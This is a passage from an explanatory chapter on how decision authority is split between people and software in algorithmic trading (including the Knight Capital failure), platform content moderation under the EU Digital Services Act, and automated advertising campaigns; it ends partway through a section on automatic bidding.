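### One order, from signal to purchase

Suppose a portfolio manager decides what a pension fund holds. A statistical model produces a signal that a company's shares are cheap. She reads the company's accounts and decides to buy 200,000 shares at about €50 each, an investment of €10 million.

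An order that large would push up the price if it reached the market all at once, so she gives it to an execution algorithm, software that splits a large "parent" order into small "child" orders. According to iason's *Algorithmic Trading* (2026), a consultancy's guide, such an algorithm receives the parent order and constraints on time, price, share of market volume and trading venues. Within those constraints, it continually decides how much to trade, when, where and how aggressively. Some products leave more of these decisions to the user. According to Trading Technologies' *MiFID II Guide for the TT Platform*, the user's settings determine how and when the platform's server sends child orders.

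The manager sets a deadline of 4 p.m. and a maximum price of €50.40, and limits the algorithm to 10% of the shares traded in the market. Before each child order leaves the firm, risk-check software compares it with limits on price, size and total exposure, and blocks it if it breaches one. The trading venue then matches the order with a seller. If something goes wrong, a member of staff can use a kill switch to cancel orders that the market has not yet executed.

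If each child order is for 250 shares, the algorithm decides the details of 800 orders, while the manager makes one decision to buy. But the manager's decision puts much more money at risk. If the share trades between €49.80 and €50.40 that day, the algorithm's timing can change the cost by at most 60 cents a share, or €120,000 in total. If the company turns out to be a poor investment and its shares fall by 20%, the fund loses €2 million.

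The manager's constraints can also have effects she didn't intend. If only 1.5 million shares trade before the deadline, the 10% limit stops the algorithm at 150,000, and the fund buys a quarter fewer shares than she decided on.

The same firm runs an automated strategy with another €100 million. The strategy calculates a signal for each of 500 companies every minute, selects which shares to buy or sell, and sends the orders itself. An investment committee approved the strategy's objective and capped its holding in any one company at €10 million.

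### The two systems on the two schemes

A system that chooses the investments and one that only buys what the manager has chosen can be at the same level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Both are at level 7 if they trade without asking and then report each trade on a screen.

The four-stage model can distinguish a system that makes the investment decision from an algorithm that executes it, but only if the person using the model rates both on the same function. The execution algorithm's profile depends on whether the function is investing the fund's money or working an order.

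| Stage | Execution algorithm, rated on investing the money | Execution algorithm, rated on working the order | Automated strategy, rated on investing the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | None | High: collects prices and volumes | High: collects data on 500 companies |
| Information analysis | None | High: estimates how much it can buy without moving the price | High: calculates the signals |
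| Decision selection | Level 1: the manager chooses the share | Level 7: software chooses size, time and venue | Level 7: software chooses the share |
| Action implementation | High | High | High |

Both profiles of the execution algorithm are correct. The second looks just like the strategy's profile because working an order is a complete task with its own information, analysis and choices. Parasuraman and colleagues' model has no rule for choosing between a large function and a smaller one inside it, so a profile means little unless we know which function it describes.

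The six decision rights show the difference more directly.

| Right | Execution algorithm | Automated strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective and limits | The manager sets the share, quantity, deadline and maximum price | The committee sets the objective and the cap on each holding |
| Propose options | The signal model and the manager propose shares; the algorithm generates only ways to buy one | The strategy proposes shares |
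| Choose | The manager chooses the share; the algorithm chooses the details of each child order | The strategy chooses the share and the details |
| Approve or veto before execution | Risk-check software can block an order; no person approves each one | The same |
| Review and reverse afterwards | The manager can sell the shares again, at the new price and for another fee | The committee can have the shares sold, at the same kind of cost |
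| Change or withdraw the delegation | The manager can cancel the rest of the order or give it to a human trader | The committee can change the strategy or switch it off |

The two cases differ mainly in the first three rows. In both, no person approves individual orders, so people control the orders mainly by setting limits beforehand and being able to stop the system.

### How European rules classify trading

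MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention (Article 4(1)(39), quoted in European Securities and Markets Authority [ESMA], 2022). These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission.

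Software meets the EU definition of algorithmic trading if it determines even one parameter of an order. According to the European Securities and Markets Authority, this includes software that slices orders or redirects the unexecuted part of an order to another venue. The United Kingdom kept the definition after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's glossary entry *algorithmic trading* lists the exclusions, which include systems that only route orders to venues and systems that process orders without determining any trading parameter.

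Under the rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, a system only has to make decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders to count as operating with "limited or no human intervention". The manager could therefore choose every share herself and still be engaged in algorithmic trading, because the computer times her purchases.

This breadth suits a regulator that wants to supervise any software able to send faulty orders, but it makes the definition a poor measure of authority, since it treats the manager's execution algorithm and the automated strategy alike. Finextra's blog post *Don’t be fooled by statistics* says that regulators' statistics on algorithmic trading might surprise them because the definition includes everyday tools such as stop orders. Suppose the manager instructs her software to sell if the share falls to €45.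 The software will start the sale, but she has already made the decision.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms.

Transaction reports make the same distinction for individual trades. The standard RTS 22 sets out what firms must tell regulators about each transaction. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the UK text of Article 8 of RTS 22, requires the firm to identify in field 57 the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. A separate field identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution within the firm. Either field can identify a person or an algorithm, so there are four possible combinations.

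| Investment decision | Execution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A manager picks a share and a trader buys it by phone |
| Person | Algorithm | A manager picks a share and an execution algorithm buys it |
| Algorithm | Person | A strategy picks a share and a trader works the order |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | A strategy picks a share and sends the orders itself |

Unlike the ten levels, this taxonomy records a transfer of the investment decision even when the method of execution stays the same. In the third combination, a computer makes the decision and a person executes it, the reverse of ordinary task substitution.

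But each field holds only one name. If several people took the investment decision, the firm must determine which of them had primary responsibility. The field may then name one committee member for a decision that five people debated. It may also name a manager for a decision that a model effectively made, if the manager accepts every signal without checking it, as the loan officer accepted every credit score.

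Transaction reports can't reveal that manager, because they cover only completed trades. Suppose one manager receives 290 recommendations from a model, refuses 40 and buys the other 250. A second manager receives 250 and approves them all unread. Both firms report 250 purchases with a person as the decision-maker. The 40 refusals are the best evidence that the first manager really decides, but they produce no transactions to report.

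Article 8 also covers only decisions made for the firm itself or under a discretionary mandate, in which a client lets the firm choose the investments. If the pension fund manager sends her order to a bank and the bank's algorithm buys the shares, the bank has no investment decision-maker of its own to name, so a regulator has to look beyond the bank's report to find out who chose them.

### What supervisors have measured

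The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey with the FCA, covered 118 firms across finance, not just trading. They reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI. Of those uses, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions but firms designed it to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

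A share of uses does not measure the share of decisions, because a fraud filter that blocks a million payments a day and a tool that an analyst opens once a week each count as one use.

The next edition, published on 26 October 2026, included questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 105 of them completed the full survey, which contained these questions.

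| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

These shares add up to 150%, so many firms must have reported more than one kind of agent. The 2% is about two firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that most agents recommend actions while people remain responsible for deciding and executing. This division of work is roughly level 4.

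The survey's categories are also a taxonomy, but they don't clearly rank agents by authority. An agent that acts within predefined rules may never need approval, while one with conditional autonomy sometimes does. Which has more authority depends on how restrictive the rules are and which actions need approval. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the results describe only the firms that took part, and that they are difficult to compare with 2024 because the respondents and questions changed.

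凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Under such a policy, a person does not necessarily decide every trade, because a firm that doesn't count hand-written rules as AI could still let a program use them to decide what to buy.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, 30% of respondents were using AI agents, including for some trading-related work. The regulator said controls should match an application's permissions and potential impact, and it did not require a person to approve every action. This is sensible for trading because a person could not meaningfully approve 800 child orders a day alongside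 other work.

### Limits as decisions made in advance

Whoever sets a trading limit exercises authority over orders that don't exist yet. Suppose the manager means to buy 200,000 shares but types 2,000,000, which would cost €100 million. The firm's maximum order, perhaps set months earlier, is €20 million, so the risk-check software blocks hers. If she really did want to spend €100 million, whoever can raise the limit would have to decide whether to allow it.

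The software here checks a person's orders, like the gauge that blocks a jet's reverse thrusters. The ten levels of automation don't cover this kind of check. The software also checks the algorithms' orders, so people can govern a system that is too fast for them to supervise order by order.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 has required brokers with market access to have controls on their orders since 2011. The Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the rule's main requirements. The controls must be reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

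The thresholds have to apply to total exposure as well as to single orders. If a fault made the manager's algorithm send its 800 child orders ten times, the fund would spend €100 million, but each order would be worth only €12,500 and would pass a €20 million limit on order size.

RTS 6 also requires pre-trade limits, and it assigns some decisions about trading systems to people. The European Commission requires a person designated by senior management to review any material change to the live trading environment before the firm makes it. Article 5, whose UK text appears in the FCA's *Resilience of trading systems* (2017), requires firms to establish methods for developing and testing an algorithm before they deploy it. Under Article 2, in the chapter *General organisational requirements*, compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill switch or be able at all times to contact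 someone who does.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how firms that trade with their own money complied with RTS 6. The sample contained ten firms, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*. Many had improved their governance since the previous review in 2018, but the FCA still found material weaknesses in compliance oversight, testing and surveillance for market abuse. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations with two firms to make sure they progressed towards meeting the requirements. Ten firms are too few to show how common the weaknesses are across the industry.

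### Knight Capital and the right to stop a system

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost control of SMARS, a system that was only supposed to execute other people's decisions. SMARS received parent orders and sent child orders to the market to fill them. At the time, Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, and SMARS alone handled 1% or more of all such trading.

Knight had installed new code on SMARS during the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old function, so orders with that setting started it again on the eighth server. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed purchases, so the function no longer stopped when an order was full. The server kept sending child orders for parent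 orders that the market had already filled.

The SEC found that 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight unintentionally bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and, in 74 others, sold a net $3.15 billion of shares that it then owed. It eventually lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million per minute of the fault.

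Knight's staff could have learned of the problem early. From about 8:01 a.m., nearly an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error with the old function. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account that collected unmatched trades. They couldn't quickly tell where the position came from, because the account combined trades from several sources.

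Knight could have disconnected SMARS at any point, but it had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. It relied mainly on its technology team, who tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

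Knight had the authority to stop SMARS, its order router, but had not decided who should do so or on what evidence. Disconnecting the router would also have stopped legitimate customer orders, which may have made people reluctant to act before they understood the fault. A kill switch would have limited the damage, but cancelling open orders would not have undone the trades already executed.

An automatic limit would have acted faster than even a decisive person. The account that collected the unmatched trades had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could block orders. The two unwanted positions together grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working cut-off at $2 million could have stopped the system in about one second. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, based on profit and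 loss.

Knight also had a price limit on its orders, but the limit did not apply to the 212 orders, which it had received before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it might not have caught the child orders, because the main fault was their number.

The chief executive had signed the annual certification five months earlier. It referred to "processes" for complying with the rule instead of certifying that the controls complied, an error he did not notice. He was formally responsible for the controls, but he had little basis for judging them because the company's reviews had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

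Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced that the company would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

### How well the schemes describe trading

The four-stage model usefully separates choosing a share from buying it. Regulators need that separation to know whom to question about a trade, and RTS 22 makes it usable by attaching names to each step. The ten levels alone don't show it, because they put the manager's execution algorithm and the automated strategy at the same level.

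Both schemes would have described SMARS as it was meant to work. Its profile for investing would have shown no automation of decision selection and extensive automation of action implementation, because Knight's customers had chosen what to trade. That profile would have been accurate on 31 July, but it would not have shown that the router could build up billions of dollars in positions that no person or investment algorithm had chosen. A router with the same profile and a working $2 million cut-off would have been much less risky.

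A description of a trading system therefore needs to include, besides its profile, at least how much the system can trade before something blocks it, and who can stop it and on what evidence. These facts are useful even when nothing malfunctions, because they show how much discretion the committee has given the automated strategy. The strategy's profile would be the same whether its cap was €10 million or €100 million per company.

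## Content moderation: who detects and who decides

Content moderation is finding posts that break the law or a platform's rules, and then deleting, hiding or otherwise restricting them. A social network limits its moderation software mainly with a threshold, a score above which the software may remove a post by itself, whereas the investment committee in the previous example limited its trading software with a cap on each holding. Since 2023 the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required the largest platforms to declare, for each restriction, whether software found the post and whether software made the decision.

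### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a photographer uploads a picture of an injured protester to a social network that bans graphic violence but allows news reporting. A classifier, software trained on earlier decisions to sort posts into categories, gives the picture a 93% probability of breaking the rule. The network removes any post above 90%, leaves up any below 40%, and sends the rest to human moderators. The software removes the picture within a second and sends the photographer the reason. She complains, and four days later a staff member recognises the picture as news and restores it.

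The same afternoon, a picture of a boxing match scores 0.7 and goes into the queue. A moderator sees the picture, the rule it may break and the score, and clicks "remove". A third picture shows a real beating but scores only 0.3 because it is dark and blurred, so it stays up and nobody receives a notice.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the boxing picture is at level 5, because the software carries out its suggestion once a person approves. The level for the photographer's picture depends on which person is counted. It looks like level 7 if that person is the photographer, who doesn't operate the system but is informed after the software acts. It is level 8 if the moderators are counted, because they would learn of the removal only if they looked it up.

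Software collects and scores every upload and carries out every removal, so of the four stages in the model, only decision selection varies in its level of automation. That stage is at level 5 for posts in the queue and level 7 or 8 for posts above the threshold. The automation profile varies from case to case, as it does at the Maastricht control centre, and here the thresholds determine which profile applies.

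| Right | The photographer's picture (0.93) | The boxing picture (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective and limits | Policy staff write the rules and set the thresholds | The same |
| Propose options | The classifier flags the picture | The same |
| Choose | The software | The moderator |
| Approve or veto before execution | Nobody | The moderator |
| Review and reverse afterwards | Complaints staff, if she complains | Complaints staff, if the user complains |
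| Change or withdraw the delegation | Managers can move the thresholds or switch off the classifier | The same |

The photographer holds none of these rights. She can start a review, but someone else decides it.

### How a threshold settles borderline cases

The formula for the physician's treatment software also gives the threshold for removing a post. If w is the harm from a wrongful removal and m is the harm from a missed violation, removing the post does less expected harm than leaving it up when the probability of a violation is greater than w / (w + m). The threshold is 0.8 if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, and 0.9 if it is nine times as bad.

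Suppose 6,000 posts a day score between 0.8 and 0.9, and 5,100 of them break the rules. Removing them all takes down 900 legitimate posts. If the network counts a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a missed violation, removing them all has a weighted harm of 3,600, compared with 5,100 for leaving them up, so it removes all 6,000. If it counts a wrongful removal as nine times as bad, the harm of removal rises to 8,100, so it leaves them all up. The posts, the classifier and the level of automation are the same in both cases, so whoever chose the ratio decided what happens to these 6,000 posts a day without seeing any of them.

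A human queue adds the burden of review. Suppose a missed violation counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful removal as 4, and a review as 0.4, and moderators are always right. Automatic removal then has a lower expected loss than review when the probability of a violation is above 0.9, and leaving a post up does when it is below 0.4. These are the two thresholds in the photographer's example. If a wrongful removal counted as 9, the upper threshold would rise to about 0.96, and a moderator would have seen her picture before it came down. But if the loss from a review doubled to 0.8, both thresholds would meet at 0.8 and software would make all the decisions that moderators had made, although nobody had changed their mind about how bad a wrongful removal is.

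These calculations assume the scores are accurate. If only 80 of every 100 pictures scoring 0.93 broke the rule, removing all 100 would cost 80 and reviewing them would cost 40, so the network should send them to moderators.

Outsiders can't learn a platform's values for w and m from its statements, but the largest platforms have to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares these figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96, meaning that 96 of every 100 posts its systems identified as violations were violations, and a recall of 0.52, meaning that the systems caught only 52 of every 100 violations. TikTok reported a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.94.

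Raising a threshold usually increases precision and reduces recall, so Facebook may be more concerned about wrongful removals, or it may have a weaker classifier or posts that are harder to classify. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content, which would mean its systems missed nearly every violation. That figure is so far from the others that the platforms may have been measuring different things.

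The law also affects the ratio. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) notes that platforms can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, and that they may remove too much to be safe. A fine for leaving illegal posts up raises m and lowers the threshold. Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025, announcing that its systems would need much more confidence before taking a post down.

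### The Digital Services Act as a taxonomy

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to send a user a "statement of reasons" whenever it removes or restricts something the user posted. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields that platforms fill in. One field records, as yes or no, whether the platform detected the content by automated means. Another records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. A third gives the source, such as a user's notice or the platform's own initiative.

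The first two fields allow six combinations. The photographer's picture counts as automated detection with a fully automated decision. If a user reports a picture and software then recognises it as a copy of a banned one and removes it, the decision is still fully automated, but the detection is not. If software finds a post and a moderator decides what to do without further automated help, only the detection is automated. Like the European rules for reporting trades, this taxonomy can show that a decision has passed to software even when the method of finding cases stays the same.

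The boxing picture is harder to classify. A moderator made the decision, but the classifier had suggested it and software carried it out, so "partially automated" and "not automated" both seem reasonable.

The statements also omit much of what determines authority. They have no field for the threshold or the person who set it. The database doesn't contain the moderated posts, so a researcher can't check whether a decision was right. Platforms file statements only about restrictions, so the database has no record of the decision to leave up the blurred picture of the beating.

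### Billions of statements, mostly about shopping

On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed that 367 platforms had submitted 3,804,771,378 statements about moderation decisions over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. The platforms had marked 43% of these decisions as fully automated.

We can learn little about social networks from this percentage, because most statements concern products for sale. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and found that Google Shopping had filed 52.2% of them. Maynard's undated blog post, *DSA Statements of Reasons*, says that Google Shopping files the large majority, hundreds of millions a month, and that nearly all of these are about product listings. The eight largest social networks filed 630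 million in the whole second half of 2025.

One company's labelling can therefore change the overall share of statements marked "fully" automated. If a service that filed 60% of all statements changed half of them from "fully" to "partially" automated, that share would fall by 30 percentage points, even if no social network changed anything.

Kaushal and colleagues also found that platforms based 99.8% of the restrictions on their own terms of service and only 0.2% on illegality. This suggests that companies, not legislators, usually set the objective for moderation, although the figure overstates their role because several platforms file content under their own terms when it breaks both those terms and the law. Of the eight social networks, only Snapchat systematically marked such cases in late 2025. It marked 28.9% of the restrictions under its own terms as also involving illegal content.

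### What platforms declared

In the ten-day sample, X, LinkedIn and Booking.com reported no automated decisions, while AliExpress, Google Maps, Google Shopping and TikTok marked most or all of their decisions as fully automated.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) covers 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days, but only from the eight largest social networks. TikTok marked 92% of its statements as fully automated in both detection and decision. YouTube used every combination. In 51% of its statements, software detected the content and a person decided, while 28% were fully automated and 16% involved no automation.

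They then compared the statements with the same companies' transparency reports. The periods overlap only partly, but some of the differences are too large for that to explain.

| Platform | Statements in the database, late 2023 | The platform's own report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 99% detected automatically with a partially automated decision; none fully automated | Removed 94% of removed content automatically |
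| Instagram | 93% detected automatically with a partially automated decision; none fully automated | Removed 98% of removed content automatically |
| X | No automation in any statement | Used automated means for 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts |
| TikTok | Removed 95% of removed content automatically, excluding advertisements | Removed 45% automatically |
| LinkedIn | Detected 85% automatically | Detected 99% automatically |

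TikTok's mismatch runs the other way from Meta's and X's, so the companies were not all understating their automation to the same audience.

Papaevangelou and Votta analysed 439 million statements from the same eight networks, covering September 2023 to January 2024. Platforms applied 99% of their decisions uniformly across the EU or the wider European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported decisions for particular countries. Automated decisions were faster and more often uniform. In France, where people detected more of the content, TikTok's median delay exceeded 30 days.

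Uniform rules concentrate authority, much as the online loan system moved it from individual officers to one credit committee. A threshold set once applies to both a joke in Finnish and a news photograph in Portuguese. But the correlation doesn't prove that automation makes moderation uniform. Platforms may send cases under national law to human reviewers because those cases are harder, and harder cases take longer.

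The labels had changed little two years later. In the second half of 2025, TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, Facebook and Instagram still marked none, and X still marked nearly all as not automated. TikTok put hundreds of British moderators' jobs at risk in August 2025 while expanding its use of AI, but such cuts may barely affect these labels. A company that already calls every decision "partially automated" could replace most of its moderators and keep using the same label.

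### What counts as "fully automated"

According to Facebook's 2023 report, technology detects and removes violating content automatically in most cases. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen "partially automated" in the database because its staff check the tools' accuracy. The researchers disagree with that choice because no person takes part in the moderation action itself.

Both answers reasonably describe the same system. Meta's staff can inspect past decisions and adjust the tools, so people have the right to review decisions and change what is delegated, but nobody approves a particular removal beforehand. If any human involvement makes a decision "partially automated", almost no decision will count as "fully automated", because people write the rules and label the examples from which classifiers learn. The label "fully automated" is more informative if it means that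 no person chose or approved the individual restriction. The decision about the photographer's picture would then be fully automated, however many engineers supervised the classifier.

This doesn't explain every mismatch. In their 2026 study, Trujillo and colleagues counted partially and fully automated decisions together, which removes the disagreement over Meta's label. The database and the platforms' own reports then differed fairly little for Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, but Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn declared far more automation in their reports than in the database.

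YouTube's advertisements are the clearest case, because the number restricted is nearly the same in both sources, at 49.0 million in the database and 48.3 million in YouTube's report. Yet on the researchers' measure of effect size, the gap between the automated shares in the two sources is as large as the gap between 50% and 99.9%. YouTube seems to have described largely the same actions in two ways.

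X's figures have a more basic problem, since its statements don't match its own report. It filed only about 218,000 statements in the half-year, all about illegal content that someone had reported, and marked nearly all of them as decided without automation on the day the content appeared. Its report for the same months counts 20.9 million actions X took on its own initiative under its terms of service. The researchers think separate teams may prepare the two sets of data. They call the statements implausible but rate the report among the best of the eight, so the fault probably lies in the statements rather than in X's knowledge of its own moderation.

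In July 2025 the Commission introduced standard templates for the reports and adjusted the database to match, but companies still interpreted "solely", "partially" and "not" automated differently. Trujillo and colleagues recommend more explicit definitions. A useful definition would classify each individual restriction by who could have stopped it before it took effect, because the answer is the same whichever team fills in the form.

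### Complaints and the limits of automation

The DSA lets software make a first decision alone but restricts its role in handling complaints. Under Article 20, users can challenge a platform's decision to restrict a post or leave one up, and the platform must reverse a decision that turns out to be unjustified. Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

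Lawyers disagree about how much work this leaves for people. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that staff must supervise the complaint system but need not examine every complaint. They rely partly on the Act's preamble, which says that complaint-handling "systems" should be subject to human review. They also note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. If even a small share of users complained, overworked moderators would probably rubber-stamp the software's decisions. They would prefer that well-trained staff examine representative samples, correct the software, and give a full hearing to people who lose their whole account.

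This reading is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 20(6), which applies to decisions on complaints and not just to the system that produces those decisions. If software alone rejects the photographer's complaint, checking a sample of other people's complaints does not seem to make the decision on hers less automated.

Sampling also mainly helps future users rather than the people who complained. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 complaints a day and its software wrongly rejects 500 of them. Staff who check a random 400 complaints will find about 20 wrongful rejections, which is enough to reveal the fault and improve future decisions, but the other 480 complaints stay rejected. Under this arrangement, staff can change what the software does but rarely use their right to reverse individual decisions. Griffin and Stallman are probably right that sampling would prevent more mistakes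 than hurried reviews, but the photographer would still want a person to review her picture.

Users can also take a dispute outside the company, to independent bodies that hear such cases under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. Jahangir notes in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* that platforms sometimes didn't give these bodies the disputed content to review. The bodies can't impose a binding settlement, so the platform still decides whether to reverse its own decision unless a court intervenes.

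Some complaints ask platforms to remove more content. HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, tested the complaint process from the targets' side on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. For its *Rights without Reach* (2025), lawyers selected content that was highly likely to be illegal. The test covered 301 reported items, 134 internal complaints and 50 proceedings before outside bodies. Someone who reports a threat that the platform leaves up has the opposite complaint from the photographer's, so a single reversal rate can combine wrongful removals with wrongful decisions to leave content up.

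Platforms now publish the outcomes of complaints in their standard reports, including how many decisions they reversed and how many complaints ended without a decision, for example because the user withdrew. In the reports for late 2025, only Pinterest recorded any partial reversals, at 0.5%. The statements in the database have no field for a later appeal, so researchers can't use them to compare how often fully automated and human decisions are overturned.

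Reversal rates are also easy to misread. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly, and 1,000 users complain. If the platform reverses 600 removals, it has reversed 60% of the removals users complained about but only 0.6% of all removals. If it then hides the complaint form, so that only 100 users complain and 90 of them win, reversals rise to 90% of complaints and fall to 0.09% of removals, while the true error rate is still 10%. Examining a random sample of removals, as Griffin and Stallman recommend for supervising the software, would give a much better estimate of the error rate.

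## Advertising: who sets the goal and who chooses the audience and the bid

Platforms such as Google and Meta sell advertising space and supply the software that decides how to spend an advertiser's money on it. Advertisers once made most of these decisions themselves. Both companies now offer campaigns in which the advertiser states a goal and a budget, and software chooses the audience, sets the bids and often writes the wording.

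### One campaign, by hand and automatically

Suppose a shop sells walking boots online and spends up to €200 a day on ads. In a manual campaign, its marketing manager chooses online sales as the objective and limits the audience to people aged 30 to 60 who are interested in hiking. She writes three ads, picks where they can appear and sets a maximum bid. Whenever someone in that audience opens the app, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person and shows the winner's ad. The platform later reports how many people saw the shop's ads, how many clicked on them and how many bought boots.

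Even in this campaign, the platform's software, not the manager, selects who sees the ads. If 400,000 people fit her description and her budget pays for 1,500 impressions (single showings of an ad) a day, the software selects which of them see one.

In an automated campaign, the advertiser leaves more of the steps to the platform. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* describes a product that runs one campaign across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and Google's other channels. Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* describes the nearest equivalent on Facebook and Instagram.

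| Step | Manual campaign | Performance Max | Advantage+ sales campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Advertiser | Advertiser, with an optional target for cost or return | Advertiser |
| Budget | Advertiser divides it among audiences | Advertiser sets the total; software spends it across channels | Advertiser sets the total; software divides it among groups of ads |
| Audience | Advertiser defines it | Advertiser gives hints; software finds customers | Advertiser can give suggestions; software finds customers |
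| Placement | Advertiser | Software | Software |
| Text and images | Advertiser | Advertiser supplies material; software combines it and can add its own | Advertiser supplies material; optional features alter it or add to it |
| Bid | Advertiser sets a maximum | Software | Software, within an optional cap |
| Report | Platform | Platform | Platform |

Google also offers AI Max, a set of features for ordinary search campaigns, in which advertisers traditionally listed the keywords they wanted to match. When an advertiser turns AI Max on, Google's software finds more searches to match, rewrites the ad and picks the page on the advertiser's site where a customer lands. The advertiser can switch off each of these functions separately.

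Meta has its own small taxonomy of automation. A campaign is "Advantage+ on" if its budget, audience and placements are all automated, and "off" otherwise. Meta (2025) told developers that an "on" campaign had reached "an optimal level of automation". In a campaign with ten groups of ads, only one group needs an automated audience, but a placement restriction in any group makes the whole campaign "off". The label does not depend on whether software altered the ads, which is the change advertisers have complained about most.

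### Which rights pass to the platform

| Right | Manual campaign | Automated campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Set the objective and limits | The advertiser | The advertiser, using whatever limits the platform offers |
| Propose options | The advertiser writes the ads and describes the audience | The advertiser and the platform's software |
| Choose | The advertiser chooses the audience and maximum bid; the software chooses among eligible people | The software |
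| Approve or veto before execution | The advertiser approves each ad, but not each impression | The advertiser approves what she uploads, but not always what the software makes from it |
| Review and reverse afterwards | The advertiser can stop an ad, relying largely on the platform's reports | The same |
| Change or withdraw the delegation | The advertiser can change the settings or leave | The same, but the platform can also add, remove and switch on features |

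The advertiser's limits may be weaker than they look. On Meta, an age range can be a limit or a suggestion that the software may go beyond. To confine ads to a list of existing customers, a developer has to set a separate value to zero so that Meta's software doesn't relax the restriction.

In Google's search ads, an advertiser can "pin" a headline so that it appears in a particular position. An investment firm might pin a warning that customers can lose money, but Google's software may ignore the pin if the firm lets Google choose the landing page. According to Google's FAQ, advertisers can remove text that AI Max generates but cannot create, edit or customise it, so they can reverse the software's choice of wording but not propose a replacement.

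Google has returned some controls to advertisers since it introduced Performance Max in 2021. They can now list searches where their ads shouldn't appear, exclude brands and see which creative material performed well. AI Max reports show which searches its software found and which landing pages it selected. Advertisers can therefore set limits and check results, but the software still chooses each audience and bid.

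### How automatic bidding works

The boot shop's manager can set a target return on ad spend of τ, meaning at least τ euros in sales for every euro spent. The platform's software then decides how much to bid for each impression.

Suppose an impression is worth v to the shop and costs p. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, so the shop's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. The software wants to buy the impressions with the greatest total value, subject to this constraint:

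total spending ≤ total value / τ

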